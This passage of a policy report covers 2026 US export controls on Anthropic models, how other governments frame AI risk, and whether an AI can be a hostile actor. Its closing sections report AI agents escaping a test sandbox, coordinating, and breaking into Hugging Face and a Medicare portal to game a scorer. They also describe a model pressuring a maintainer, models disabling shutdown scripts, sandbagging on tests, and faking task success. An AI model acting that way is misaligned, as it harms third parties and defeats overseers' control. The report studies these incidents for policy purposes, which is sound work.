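The government's best reply may be that access does eventually give away some of the technology, because of distillation. Harvard Law Review answers by comparing models to object code, the form of software a computer runs, which is produced from the readable source code that programmers write. A skilled person can sometimes work backwards from object code to something like the source, but the same regulations still exclude object code from deemed exports. By analogy, access to a model should not count as a release just because laborious copying is possible.

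The comparison is good but imperfect, because Anthropic's complaints against Chinese companies suggest that laborious copying was more than theoretical. That would support limits on suspicious accounts or huge volumes of questions, but it is a weak reason to cut off a person who asks ten questions a day.

Rozenshtein considers another theory, that the controlled technology is the model's answers. The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item, which might cover instructions for attacking a computer system. This theory could justify blocking certain answers, but it fits poorly with a letter that restricted two whole models and, as Harvard Law Review observes, did not name the controlled items that their answers would help anyone make.

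The administration had other laws available, but none fit easily. Sanctions law already restricts some cloud services for Russia, but it exempts "informational materials", which might include what a chatbot writes. Mayer Brown suggests that the bureau could instead put models above a stated technical level into a temporary category on its control list, so that every developer could see what the government was worried about. Under the rules in June 2026, the Commerce Department had a fairly good claim to control foreign employees' access to the weights, but it was doubtful that it could control everyone else's use of the models.

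### Eighteen days

Legion LegalTech, an American start-up with employees in Canada, had built its product on Fable 5 and was the first customer to go to court. It sued the government in Washington on 23 June, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reported that Legion asked the judge to cancel the order, arguing that it exceeded the Export Control Reform Act and other statutes. Legion also invoked the protection for informational materials. The Act exempts most decisions made under it from the usual court review of government agencies, so Legion's best chance was to show that the department had acted outside the Act.

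On 26 June Lutnick partly relented. In a new letter, he allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, including major companies and government agencies, according to Albergotti and Smith's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic could use it. Lutnick wrote that his department had examined "diversion risks", meaning the chance that the model would end up with somebody else, and was satisfied with the precautions. In return, Anthropic had promised to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases, though the letter gave no further details, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

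The more powerful model became available again first, while Fable 5, the version with stronger guardrails, remained unavailable. This order makes sense if the government cares mainly about who holds a capability. An arms exporter may sell a missile to an approved air force but not a much weaker weapon to the general public. The order makes less sense if the government was worried about a fault in Fable's guardrails that Anthropic could repair.

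The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Lutnick wrote that officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests, according to Bove (2026) in Fortune. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models* adds that the company had strengthened its safety measures. Those measures are weak evidence that the government had found a real problem, because a company that has lost its main new product will add whatever precautions officials ask for, necessary or not.

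As of early December, no ruling in Legion's case was publicly known. Courts usually decline to rule on an order the government has withdrawn, but they can make an exception when the government could easily do the same thing again. Unless a judge hears the case under that exception or Congress changes the law, nobody will know whether using an AI model counts as an export until the department sends another letter.

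### Licensing in practice

OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were still restricted. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI opened the new model only to a small group of partners and told officials who they were. Sam Altman called this "bad news" in a public post and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad release. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which recounts these events, treats the clearance as the moment government approval became a formal practice.

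Adam Conner, the think tank's vice president for technology policy, wrote that article in August. In *The Many Open Questions*, published in Lawfare, Conner (2026) again called the result a "de facto AI model licensing system". He attributes it to a combination of steps. The order of 2 June invited companies to show their models to the government, the letter of 12 June showed what could happen to a company that displeased the government, and OpenAI then agreed to a request it might otherwise have resisted. Conner accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, but he objects that Congress never granted this power and that the administration exercises it in near-total secrecy.

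People well outside Conner's political camp reached the same conclusion. *What Should Be Done* (2026), published by the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, cites Fable and GPT-5.6 as proof that the voluntary programme has become compulsory in practice, as its author had warned it would when the president signed the order.

The best evidence for this view came from the government. At the July hearing, Rep. Ami Bera asked how the government could make the next developer come forward under a voluntary scheme. Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit their models if they didn't follow the procedure in the order. The procedure is hard to call voluntary if companies can be penalized for skipping it.

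Defenders of the administration can point out that no law requires developers to submit models, and that the order expressly disclaims licensing. Two companies in one month are also a small sample. OpenAI may have had its own reasons for caution, and many safety researchers had been asking for a short delay for testing. The administration also had a reason to act by letter, since ordinary rulemaking could have taken months while Fable was in public use.

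Still, a formal licensing system would give developers more protection than they had in the summer of 2026. A licence applicant normally knows the standard, can challenge the decision, and may sell the product after approval. AI developers risked refusal without those assurances. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had argued days before the letter that the government should be able to block dangerous models, with outside assessments and protection against political favouritism.

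The administration completed its framework for covered models in early August but did not publish it. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, complained that outsiders could not tell which models it applied to. By October, Conner was still asking which models it applied to, who had seen it, and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with other governments. The advocacy group Protect Democracy sued for information about it (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In early November the administration was still refusing to release it.

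There is a reasonable case for keeping the tests secret, because a developer that knows the questions can train a model to fail on purpose. The rules on who decides, how long a review lasts and how a company can appeal do not need the same secrecy.

### How close to weapons control?

The June letter resembled arms control most in its reach. Ordinary American controls on goods with civilian uses depend heavily on the goods' destination and intended use. The rules for weapons are much broader. A missile manufacturer generally needs permission to show its technical drawings to a foreigner of almost any nationality, even one of its own engineers. Lutnick applied a similar rule to a chatbot with civilian uses, such as writing emails.

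For the partial release of 26 June, officials drew up a list of approved users and considered whether the model might leak from them to others, much as they would before selling military equipment. The June memorandum's plans for vetting staff and guarding data centres also come from the defence industry.

The procedure was very different from the one for weapons. The State Department publishes a list of the weapons and military technology it controls, so manufacturers know before they build something whether they will need a licence. The president must notify Congress before large arms sales. For Anthropic's models there was no published threshold, and members of Congress had to write to the commerce secretary to find out what he had done and why. The order of 2 June provides for a threshold, but the threshold is classified and did not yet exist when Lutnick sent his letter.

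The controls also applied to only one company. A government that considers a type of missile too dangerous to export does not normally restrict one manufacturer but not its competitors. If Anthropic was right that GPT-5.5 could do the same work, the letter kept very little from foreign intelligence services. Unlike controls under the Wassenaar Arrangement or the Nuclear Suppliers Group, these did not involve allies. Axios reported that the sudden loss of the models weakened allied countries' cyber defences.

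Finally, the restrictions lasted eighteen days, whereas the United States has controlled missile and nuclear technology for decades. In this respect the episode was closer to an aviation regulator grounding an aircraft after a reported fault until the manufacturer makes changes. But an aviation regulator publishes its order, applies it to every aircraft with the same fault, and doesn't distinguish between passengers by nationality. The Commerce Department used a tool designed to keep technology from foreign enemies to address what may have been a product safety problem.

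The Fable case shows that Washington can stop an American model almost immediately while its weights remain on the company's servers. Nuclear inspectors have no comparable power. Washington cannot do the same once weights are published, although Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks export controls at the right chokepoints can still reduce the risks from published weights. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that restrictions on American models could help Chinese developers sell theirs abroad.

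## Do China and other governments see the same threat?

Most governments that have written about frontier AI cite the same dangers as Washington does, namely hacking, weapons, and systems that escape human control. They disagree more about the spread of the technology. When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, it treated foreign access as the danger. Officials in Beijing and New Delhi are more likely to complain of being denied access, while officials in Brussels regulate AI as a product that must be safe to sell, whoever buys it.

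Public documents are imperfect evidence of what a government believes, because officials write some for foreign diplomats and others for their own engineers, and may leave out fears that are secret or embarrassing. The wording is still informative, particularly when a government uses different words for different audiences, as China does.

### China's two vocabularies

The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, came out of a conference in Shanghai and addresses an international audience. It does not use the terms "proliferation" or "loss of control". It calls for safe and controllable AI and for measures against "the misuse and abuse of AI technologies", but devotes far more space to data, energy, standards and help for poorer countries. It asks governments to "reduce and remove technology barriers", build open-source communities across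 borders and use the UN as the main channel for global rules. However, it calls for the open flow of only "non-sensitive" technology resources, which leaves Beijing free to decide later that some AI is sensitive.

The domestic counterpart is TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, drafted it under the guidance of the country's internet regulator. One entry covers the *kuosan* of cyberattack capability. *Kuosan* can mean any kind of spread, but it is also the word used in the Chinese name of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The committee warns that attackers can now launch complex attacks with instructions in everyday language, and might build autonomous cyber weapons and pass them on.

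The committee uses the term *shikong*, literally "losing control", for AI systems that escape control. One of the framework's five principles calls for preventing this and keeping AI under human control at all times. The preface warns that AI has begun to improve itself in a "self-accelerating" way, and questions whether humans will be able to foresee and manage its speed and direction. The committee also describes reported cases in which models altered or disabled their shutdown scripts, performed badly on purpose once they recognised a test, or broke out of a test environment into real systems to raise their scores. American and British researchers worry about the same behaviour.

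Chinese officials have come to this concern gradually. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that China's revised AI safety framework covered many more risks than the first version, while the Communist Party remained concerned with "information content risks". In China Daily, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory called the revision a "major leap" because its central aim had changed from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. 中国网信's *智启新潮护安澜* (2026), a commentary from the internet regulator's magazine, quotes President Xi telling the Politburo to prepare for technology slipping out of control.

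The 2025 framework also used "loss of control" for the risk that extremists might get knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons from a model. An American official would call that proliferation. Anyone who counts mentions of "loss of control" in Chinese documents is therefore counting two different dangers.

Even so, policymakers in Beijing largely see AI as powerful but governable, not as an emergency, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). TC260 calls innovation the first priority, and its remedies resemble those for other risky industries. 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a state radio report, describes companies testing their own systems, third parties verifying the results and regulators making spot checks. Developers may also try new products in supervised "sandboxes" where mistakes are tolerated. When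 American AI executives called for a slower pace in September, Beijing rejected the idea, according to Rao's *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (2026).

The framework is guidance, not law. But Martin (2026) points out in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that China already requires public AI services to pass a government security review and register before launch. The United States had nothing as formal in 2026, though its voluntary scheme was becoming compulsory in practice.

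### The security minister's six risks

Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, runs the country's main civilian intelligence service and secret police. On 13 September 2026, the day before TC260 released its framework, he published an article on the risks of AI. *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), from the Chinese financial website 金融界, lists the article's six headings.

He put political security first. He wrote that "hostile forces" were using fake video, generated text and automated accounts to produce rumours cheaply and in bulk, and to turn people against one another. More than 500 million people in China used AI products by June, so the potential audience was large. Hacking came second, and he named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of how much easier it had become. Espionage was third, including leaks by Chinese users who gave sensitive information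 to foreign AI services, and open-source agent tools that might let an outsider take over a device. The fourth risk was foreign technology controls. The last two were disruption to social governance, for instance through biased or unaccountable decisions, and the effect of AI on warfare.

No heading is about an AI system escaping human control, although TC260 made that a leading concern the next day. The two bodies do not necessarily disagree, because an intelligence service looks for enemies and a standards committee looks for faults in technology. American agencies divide the work in a similar way.

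Chen's fears about hacking closely match Washington's. Martin notes that the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned in June that frontier models could transform cyber operations within months. Each side mostly worries about the other. Chen did not accuse anyone of using either American model against China, or discuss China's own hacking. A few days earlier, Anthropic had described a Chinese-speaking group that used Claude to look for unknown flaws in software. Two of its operators were apparently undergraduates at a university in Hunan.

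Chen's first risk, to political security, has no real American equivalent. He means the security of the Party's rule and ideology, so the "harmful information" he wants to stop can include criticism that would be lawful elsewhere. A Western diplomat and a Chinese one could both sign a promise to prevent the "misuse" of AI and mean quite different things by it, though they would agree much more easily on what counts as an attack on a power station.

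### Why China supports open weights

Beijing's support for open-weight models suggests that the spread of powerful AI is not its main worry. The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* sets no capability level above which developers should keep weights private. In July 2026, Chinese ministries issued another plan that promotes open-source development and wider access to computing power, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). In September, Xi proposed an open-source AI community to the BRICS group of large emerging economies and invited its members to join the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China founded, according to InternetUA's *ШІ загрожує безпеці Китаю* (2026).

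Some of the reasons for open release are commercial. A company short of advanced chips cannot easily serve the whole world from its own data centres, but it can publish a model for others to run on theirs. Martin reports that analysts see open release partly as a way to spread Chinese technology abroad and influence technical standards.

Chinese developers also make a security argument for open-weight models, and it is stronger than American critics sometimes allow. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), they point out that cybersecurity teams can inspect an open-weight model, modify it and use it for defence. The favourite example is the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. According to 中国网信, the Chinese regulator's magazine, the site's staff asked closed American models for help,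 were refused because of rigid guardrails, and resolved the crisis with GLM-5.2, Z.ai's open-weight model. The magazine had an obvious interest in promoting this story. Still, a guardrail that cannot distinguish a defender from an attacker does hinder defence, and the defender may have only hours to find another tool.

Attackers can also download GLM-5.2. TC260 acknowledges that users may remove, weaken or bypass an open-source model's guardrails, and that nobody can repair every copy. It also criticizes closed models because their rules are opaque, hard for outsiders to audit, and impossible for users to adjust. Hendrycks and colleagues consider the impossibility of recalling weights a sufficient reason to ban the release of some models, while the Chinese committee treats it as one of several weaknesses to manage.

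The same framework lists foreign export controls as a risk to AI safety. It says that "individual countries" use them to cut off the world's AI supply chain, which threatens the supply of chips, software and services. This is partly a diplomatic complaint, but the sudden loss of a service is a real reliability problem, as Anthropic's customers experienced in June. Chen similarly accused countries with an advantage in AI of invoking "national security" to justify blacklists, control of standards and closed systems. Сизов (2026), in *Голова китайської розвідки попереджає про ризики, пов'язані зі штучним інтелектом*, connects this with Xi's objection in July to stretching the concept of national security. Beijing itself applies the concept broadly at home, including to political rumours.

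In *跨越核技术类比陷阱*, 苏 and 贾 (2025) of Shanghai Jiao Tong University call the American analogy between AI and nuclear technology a trap. They think it leads people to see that both technologies are disruptive but overlook how differently they work. They also think it leads people to treat the United States and China as a repeat of the United States and the Soviet Union, which leaves out everyone else. Rejecting the analogy doesn't require rejecting the danger, and other Chinese scholars have studied much the same threat that American writers call proliferation. After meetings with American and European counterparts in Munich, 鲁, 肖 and colleagues (2026) wrote *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响*, a Tsinghua University report on how terrorists and criminal gangs might misuse frontier AI and what governments could do about it at home and together.

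Outsiders can't easily tell how much influence such scholars have. They can read the frameworks, speeches and articles that Beijing chooses to publish, but they seldom see the arguments behind them. They don't know whether the leadership has privately decided that some future model would be too dangerous to publish. The talks on AI that China and the United States agreed to in May might help. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes a former American diplomat who valued the talks mainly for that kind of insight.

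### Britain changes a name

Britain has influenced the subject mostly through testing and diplomacy. At its Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States, China, India and Brazil, declared that frontier AI could cause "catastrophic" harm through deliberate misuse or problems of control. Britain also founded the AI Safety Institute, whose tests of open-weight models have provided some of the best evidence on how fast hacking ability spreads.

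In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference that Britain's AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The government said it would concentrate on security risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also gained a team on criminal misuse, run jointly with the interior ministry. A few days earlier, Britain and the United States had both declined to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris. Many observers reasonably took the new name as a gesture towards the Trump administration, which disliked talk of AI safety.

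The institute's work changed less than its name. It had tested from the start whether models could help with weapons and hacking, and it still studies loss of control and pays outside researchers to work on preventing it. But the change fits the theory of securitisation fairly well. Discrimination by AI systems, which nobody regards as a threat to the state, was dropped from the remit, and the institute moved closer to the police and the defence laboratories. However, the government did not give it emergency powers. It founded the institute without legal authority to block a release, so the institute has needed developers' consent to test models before launch.

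British risk planning treats AI less dramatically. The government's 2023 *National Risk Register* classified it as a "chronic" risk, a long-term problem that gradually weakens the country, rather than a sudden emergency such as a flood or a bombing. Its examples of AI risks included disinformation and lost economic competitiveness. In 2025 officials moved the chronic risks into a separate *Chronic Risks Analysis*, which lists AI among its 26 entries. These entries don't include the reasonable worst case and damage estimate that planners write for acute risks, which hospitals and emergency services use to decide what to prepare for.

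This seems sensible for AI that makes many existing threats somewhat worse, because cyberattacks and biological attacks have their own entries in the register, but it is a poor way to treat loss of control, which could be sudden and has no other obvious place there. The public register is an abridged version of a classified assessment, so British ministers may have an unpublished worst-case scenario for AI.

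### A dangerous product in the European Union

The European Union has put more of its view into law than Britain has. Its AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. That is a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's 2023 order. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet those duties. Signing is voluntary, but a company that declines must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

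The code lists four systemic risks. The first is help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, chiefly by lowering the barriers for malicious people. The second is powerful assistance with hacking. The third is loss of control, which means that humans can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", a more exact definition than most governments offer. The fourth is harmful manipulation, in which AI distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers. This is the closest Western counterpart to Chen's first risk, though Chen wants to protect a ruling party from voters, while European officials want to protect voters' ability to make up their own minds.

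A developer must decide beforehand how much of each risk is acceptable, test the model, reduce the danger and report serious incidents. The European Commission can order a developer to restrict a model's availability on the European market or withdraw it, and can fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. Regulators of medicines and machinery use similar tools.

Product regulators assume that a proper design can make something safe enough to sell, whereas arms-control officials assume that a weapon is most dangerous when it works as designed, so they focus on who is getting it. Under the AI Act, a model must meet the same standard whether the customer is French or Chinese, and the rules barely cover what a European company sells outside the Union. This approach would have suited the reported weakness in Fable 5's guardrails better than an export order did, but it is less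 suited to dealing with an intelligence service that wants a capable model for its own purposes.

The EU's treaties leave national security to member governments, and the Act excludes military and national-security uses, so its lack of military language does not prove that Europeans are relaxed about military AI. Any views that French or Polish intelligence services have published on frontier AI would be in national documents.

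The European Union is cautious but friendly toward open-weight models. Developers of open-source models are exempt from some of the paperwork, unless the model poses systemic risk. Developers are also exempt from the code's security commitments, which are meant to prevent the theft of weights, if a stronger model is already available for anyone to download. The abandoned American diffusion rule had the same kind of exemption. The logic is sound, since a thief gains little from stealing a model that is worse than a free one. But this means that whenever a Chinese company publishes a very strong model, the code's security requirements are reduced for weaker European and American ones.

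*Beyond the binary*, a report by the think tank CFG, warns that neither current regulation nor built-in protections can contain the risks of open-weight models, but it still rejects a simple choice between open and closed. European governments have their own reason to avoid that choice. The French company Mistral publishes model weights, and a hospital that runs such a model on its own computers can keep using it even if the US government orders a company to cut off access.

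### Haves and have-nots

India and Brazil have objected to restrictions on a dangerous technology before. India never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which permits only five nuclear powers. Jaswant Singh, later India's foreign minister, called this arrangement "nuclear apartheid" in 1998. Brazil stayed out of the treaty for thirty years, and its diplomat João Augusto de Araújo Castro accused the great powers of using such treaties to freeze the global distribution of power.

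India also has experience of export controls on computers. In the 1980s the United States refused to sell it a top-level Cray supercomputer, fearing that it would help with weapons work. In 1988 the Indian government set up its own supercomputing centre, which completed a machine called PARAM three years later. Indian officials could conclude that a supplier that promises access for peaceful purposes may still refuse it if it suspects another use, and that a determined country can sometimes do without the supplier.

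An AI version of the treaty would have to specify which countries may develop or hold the most capable systems and which may not. The countries already ahead would presumably make that decision and include themselves among those allowed. All other countries would need permission for a technology they want for medicine, farming and schools.

The Biden administration's diffusion rule made this fear concrete. India, Brazil and Singapore were not among the eighteen close partners it favoured, so it limited how many advanced chips they could buy. It put limits on Poland too, an EU member and NATO ally, though none of the four countries had violated an agreement about AI.

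In its public statements, India puts access to AI well ahead of restricting it. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Prime Minister Narendra Modi called for "open-source systems that enhance trust and transparency" and for access to AI in poorer countries. The government's *India AI Governance Guidelines*, published that November, list malicious use and threats to national security among the dangers, but one of the seven guiding principles is "innovation over restraint". At the next global summit, which India hosted in February 2026, it promoted a voluntary Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, making a goal of the diffusion that Washington had sought to regulate.

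The same week, however, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure the supply chains for chips and AI. In 2016 it had also applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which other countries had created in response to an Indian nuclear test. India evidently objects more to being left out of exclusive groups than to the groups themselves. That does not make its complaint wrong, but it suggests that India might accept quite strict AI controls if it helped to write them. Its published guidelines come from the technology ministry, and there is little public evidence of how its armed forces and intelligence services, which face two nuclear-armed rivals next door, view the issue.

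Brazil's President Lula made a similar case when he hosted the 2025 BRICS summit, warning that AI must not become the privilege of a few countries. Singapore, which has no frontier developer, has taken another course by bringing researchers together. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers loss-of-control risk assessment and secure testing facilities. This approach may give a small state that cannot build the best models some say in how other countries test them.

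A defender of AI nonproliferation can answer that countries without frontier models may need controls most. A poor country's hospitals and banks are often easier to hack than America's, and it has less money to spend on recovery. Most governments joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because they did not want their neighbours to have the bomb, and they gained from it even though it was unequal. This is a strong argument for keeping dangerous capabilities from criminals, but a much weaker one for limiting how many chips an Indian university may buy.

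Open weights do not fully solve the inequality either. A government that downloads a Chinese model does not need Washington's permission, but it still needs chips to run the model for millions of people, and it depends on the developer to publish the next one.

### What countries said and voted for at the UN

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed without a vote to create a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Both deal only with non-military AI. The consensus broke down the next month, when Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that he rejected any attempt by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" of AI.

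In February 2026, 117 countries in the Assembly voted to appoint the panel's members, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. Two abstained, and 72 did not vote. A few days later, Secretary-General António Guterres told the summit in New Delhi that a handful of countries or a few billionaires must not decide the future of AI.

The United States was nearly alone in openly opposing a UN role in these votes, but that does not mean 117 governments agree on the danger. The panel only assesses evidence, so a country could support it because it fears catastrophe, wants help buying computers or wants to see the United States outvoted.

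The UN discusses military AI separately from civilian AI, and focuses mostly on weapons that choose their own targets. In November 2025, the General Assembly's disarmament committee backed further work on the issue by 156 votes to 5, with the United States and Russia both opposed. A civilian chatbot that helps a terrorist fits neither discussion well, because it is not a weapon that an army deploys, and most UN discussion of civilian AI is about development and unequal access.

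| Government | Main threat named | Preferred remedy | Position on open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Threats to political stability, hacking, loss of control and foreign technology controls | Testing, registration and company responsibility at home; UN-centred cooperation abroad | Strong support, though regulators acknowledge that guardrails can fail |
| United Kingdom | Help with weapons, hacking and crime; loss of control | Government testing and research with developers' consent | Tests published models; no general ban |
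| European Union | Weapons, hacking, loss of control and mass manipulation | Safety duties for any model on its market, backed by fines | Lighter paperwork, except for models with systemic risk |
| India | Exclusion from the technology, along with malicious use | Shared access and computing power, with light regulation | Support |
| Brazil | Control of AI by a few countries and companies | Rules made through the UN | Supports open-source cooperation through BRICS |
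| Singapore | Unreliable systems, including loss of control | International research and shared testing methods | Funds open models for South-East Asian languages |

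## Can an AI system itself be treated as a hostile actor?

Chinese, British and European officials all list loss of control among the dangers of frontier AI. Governments can prepare for a danger without treating it as an enemy, as they do with floods. Treating an AI system as a hostile actor means planning for it roughly as military staff plan for a foreign army, and an AI system may not fit the assumptions behind such planning.

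Military planners assume that an adversary has aims, which help them guess what it will attack. They expect it to persist, so an enemy they drive off today may return next month with a better plan. They estimate its capabilities from evidence such as budgets, bases and past operations. They also assume that it responds to threats and offers, since otherwise deterring it or negotiating with it would be pointless. American officials publicly doubted that "rogue states" would respond this way, but often acted as if they would.

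Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), who are connected with Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, think an AI system might not respond at all. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* describes a powerful AI outside human control as a possible new class of threat actor, one that existing doctrine overlooks because it deals only with human enemies. The paper's evidence on this point came mostly from research on deception, persuasion and self-copying. Within eight months of its publication in November 2025, AI agents were breaking into other people's computers.

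### Aims without an enemy

An AI system can acquire harmful aims that nobody gave it. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, uses the term misalignment for a system that pursues an objective other than the intended one. In one experiment, researchers trained a program to reach a coin at the right-hand end of obstacle courses. When they moved the coin, the program ignored it and kept going right. In another, people watching through a camera rewarded a robot arm for grasping objects. The arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping the object.

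No foreign power had tampered with either system. Misalignment also differs from ordinary unreliability. In 1991 a timing error in the software of a Patriot missile battery let an Iraqi Scud through, and 28 American soldiers died. Engineers can trace a fault like that, and a more accurate system would have been safer. But making a misaligned system more capable may only make it better at pursuing the wrong objective. Its errors are more likely to add up, because they all push in the same direction. It may also pass every test if the wrong objective happens to produce the right behaviour during testing.

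The Federation of American Scientists explains why very different objectives might lead AI systems into the same conflicts with people, an idea researchers call convergent instrumental goals. A system running a warehouse and a system searching for new drugs would both do better if they had more computing power and nobody switched them off. Either might resist a shutdown without being hostile to whoever tried to switch it off. The Federation adds that greater capability does not automatically produce harmful intent.

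So an AI system can have aims in the sense planners need, in that knowing them would help predict its next move. Finding out what they are is harder. CNAS reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of suspecting a test in more than 80 per cent of some misalignment tests, compared with less than 10 per cent for its predecessor. When Anthropic suppressed some of the internal activity associated with this awareness, the model misbehaved more. Intelligence officers face a similar problem with a suspect who behaves well after noticing the surveillance.

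Describing AI as an enemy may slightly increase the chance that it becomes misaligned. CNAS cites evidence that training models on stories about treacherous machines, and on researchers' discussions of misalignment, contributes to misaligned behaviour. Military planners' lengthy writing about machines turning on their operators could have the same effect.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the best-documented case, in July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards removed. It launched tens of thousands of agents, which are copies of a model that each work through a task on their own. OpenAI meant to keep them apart from one another and off the internet, but some of them reached the internet and broke into the model-sharing website Hugging Face.

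OpenAI then let three outside researchers examine the records over six days. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an improvised message board, leaving more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Of 533 agents already using the board when the attack began, more than 90 per cent quickly took part.

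The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass a test, which many of them could not do. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these 198 accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks mentioned on the message board. Agents had found a shortcut to the expected answers, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had got them. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, not to steal answers. OpenAI's scorer did not check how answers were obtained, so the agents gained nothing from the break-in.

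Nobody could have guessed this aim from outside. Hugging Face's security staff would have seen an intruder collecting passwords and moving from server to server, as a spy or an extortionist would. Even people who could read the agents' reasoning disagreed somewhat about the aim. Early reports, including The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, said that the agents were trying to steal solutions, and OpenAI's August account still calls the search for solutions a primary driver. Analysts who study a foreign government rarely have such good evidence, so reading a system's intentions during a crisis would probably be even harder.

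The group of agents also outlasted its individual members, as armies and criminal gangs do. Each agent stopped when its test run ended, but its notes stayed on the board for others to use. OpenAI erased an earlier board in the first week of July, as a side effect of rebuilding some software, and the agents had made another by 8 July.

Acting together also made the agents more capable. METR judged that the group reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have. The agents divided the work, recruited one another and set rules for shared tools, though they sometimes got in each other's way. A planner who had tested only one copy of the model would have underestimated what hundreds could do.

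The harm was limited. Agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained some private data and copied some private test material to a public page. They also entered systems belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal and to a user of another service, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Inside OpenAI, they gained full control of a research cluster, but OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data. OpenAI ended the test runs and quarantined the main model's weights.

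METR's findings are the best available, but they have limits. The researchers relied heavily on AI tools to read the enormous transcripts, and they say these tools are often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says the report notes any removal that mattered to its conclusions. The researchers did not study whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, which is what a defence planner would most like to know.

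### Two smaller incidents

A single OpenAI agent caused a diplomatic problem in Australia while doing ordinary research on medical spending on 19 June 2026. The agent was internal and lacked the usual guardrails of OpenAI's public models. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), it failed to get non-public data from a national health institute, then broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It retrieved both public and non-public files.

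The portal holds figures on matters such as spending. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the agent was not believed to have reached any personal information, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that the incident might also have compromised three other government systems. Nothing published suggests that the agent had any purpose beyond finishing its research.

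The UK AI Security Institute had its own incident in July. Its October report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, describes a hacking test in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute had given the model internet access and switched off its guardrails against hacking. The institute reported no harm. When researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person unconnected with the test, it attacked just as often. When they asked it separately, it often described such an attack as harmful.

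OpenAI's agents also acted against what they wrote. Many noted in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task or unethical, but joined the attack anyway. An official who interviewed either system beforehand might have been wrongly reassured.

### Would threats or offers work?

Generous and colleagues argue that deterrence needs an opponent that can perceive a threat, weigh the costs and change its behaviour to avoid punishment. They doubt that a capable, self-preserving AI outside human control would do this. Once such a system could copy itself and secure its own computing power and electricity, sanctions, lawsuits and even bombing might have little effect on it.

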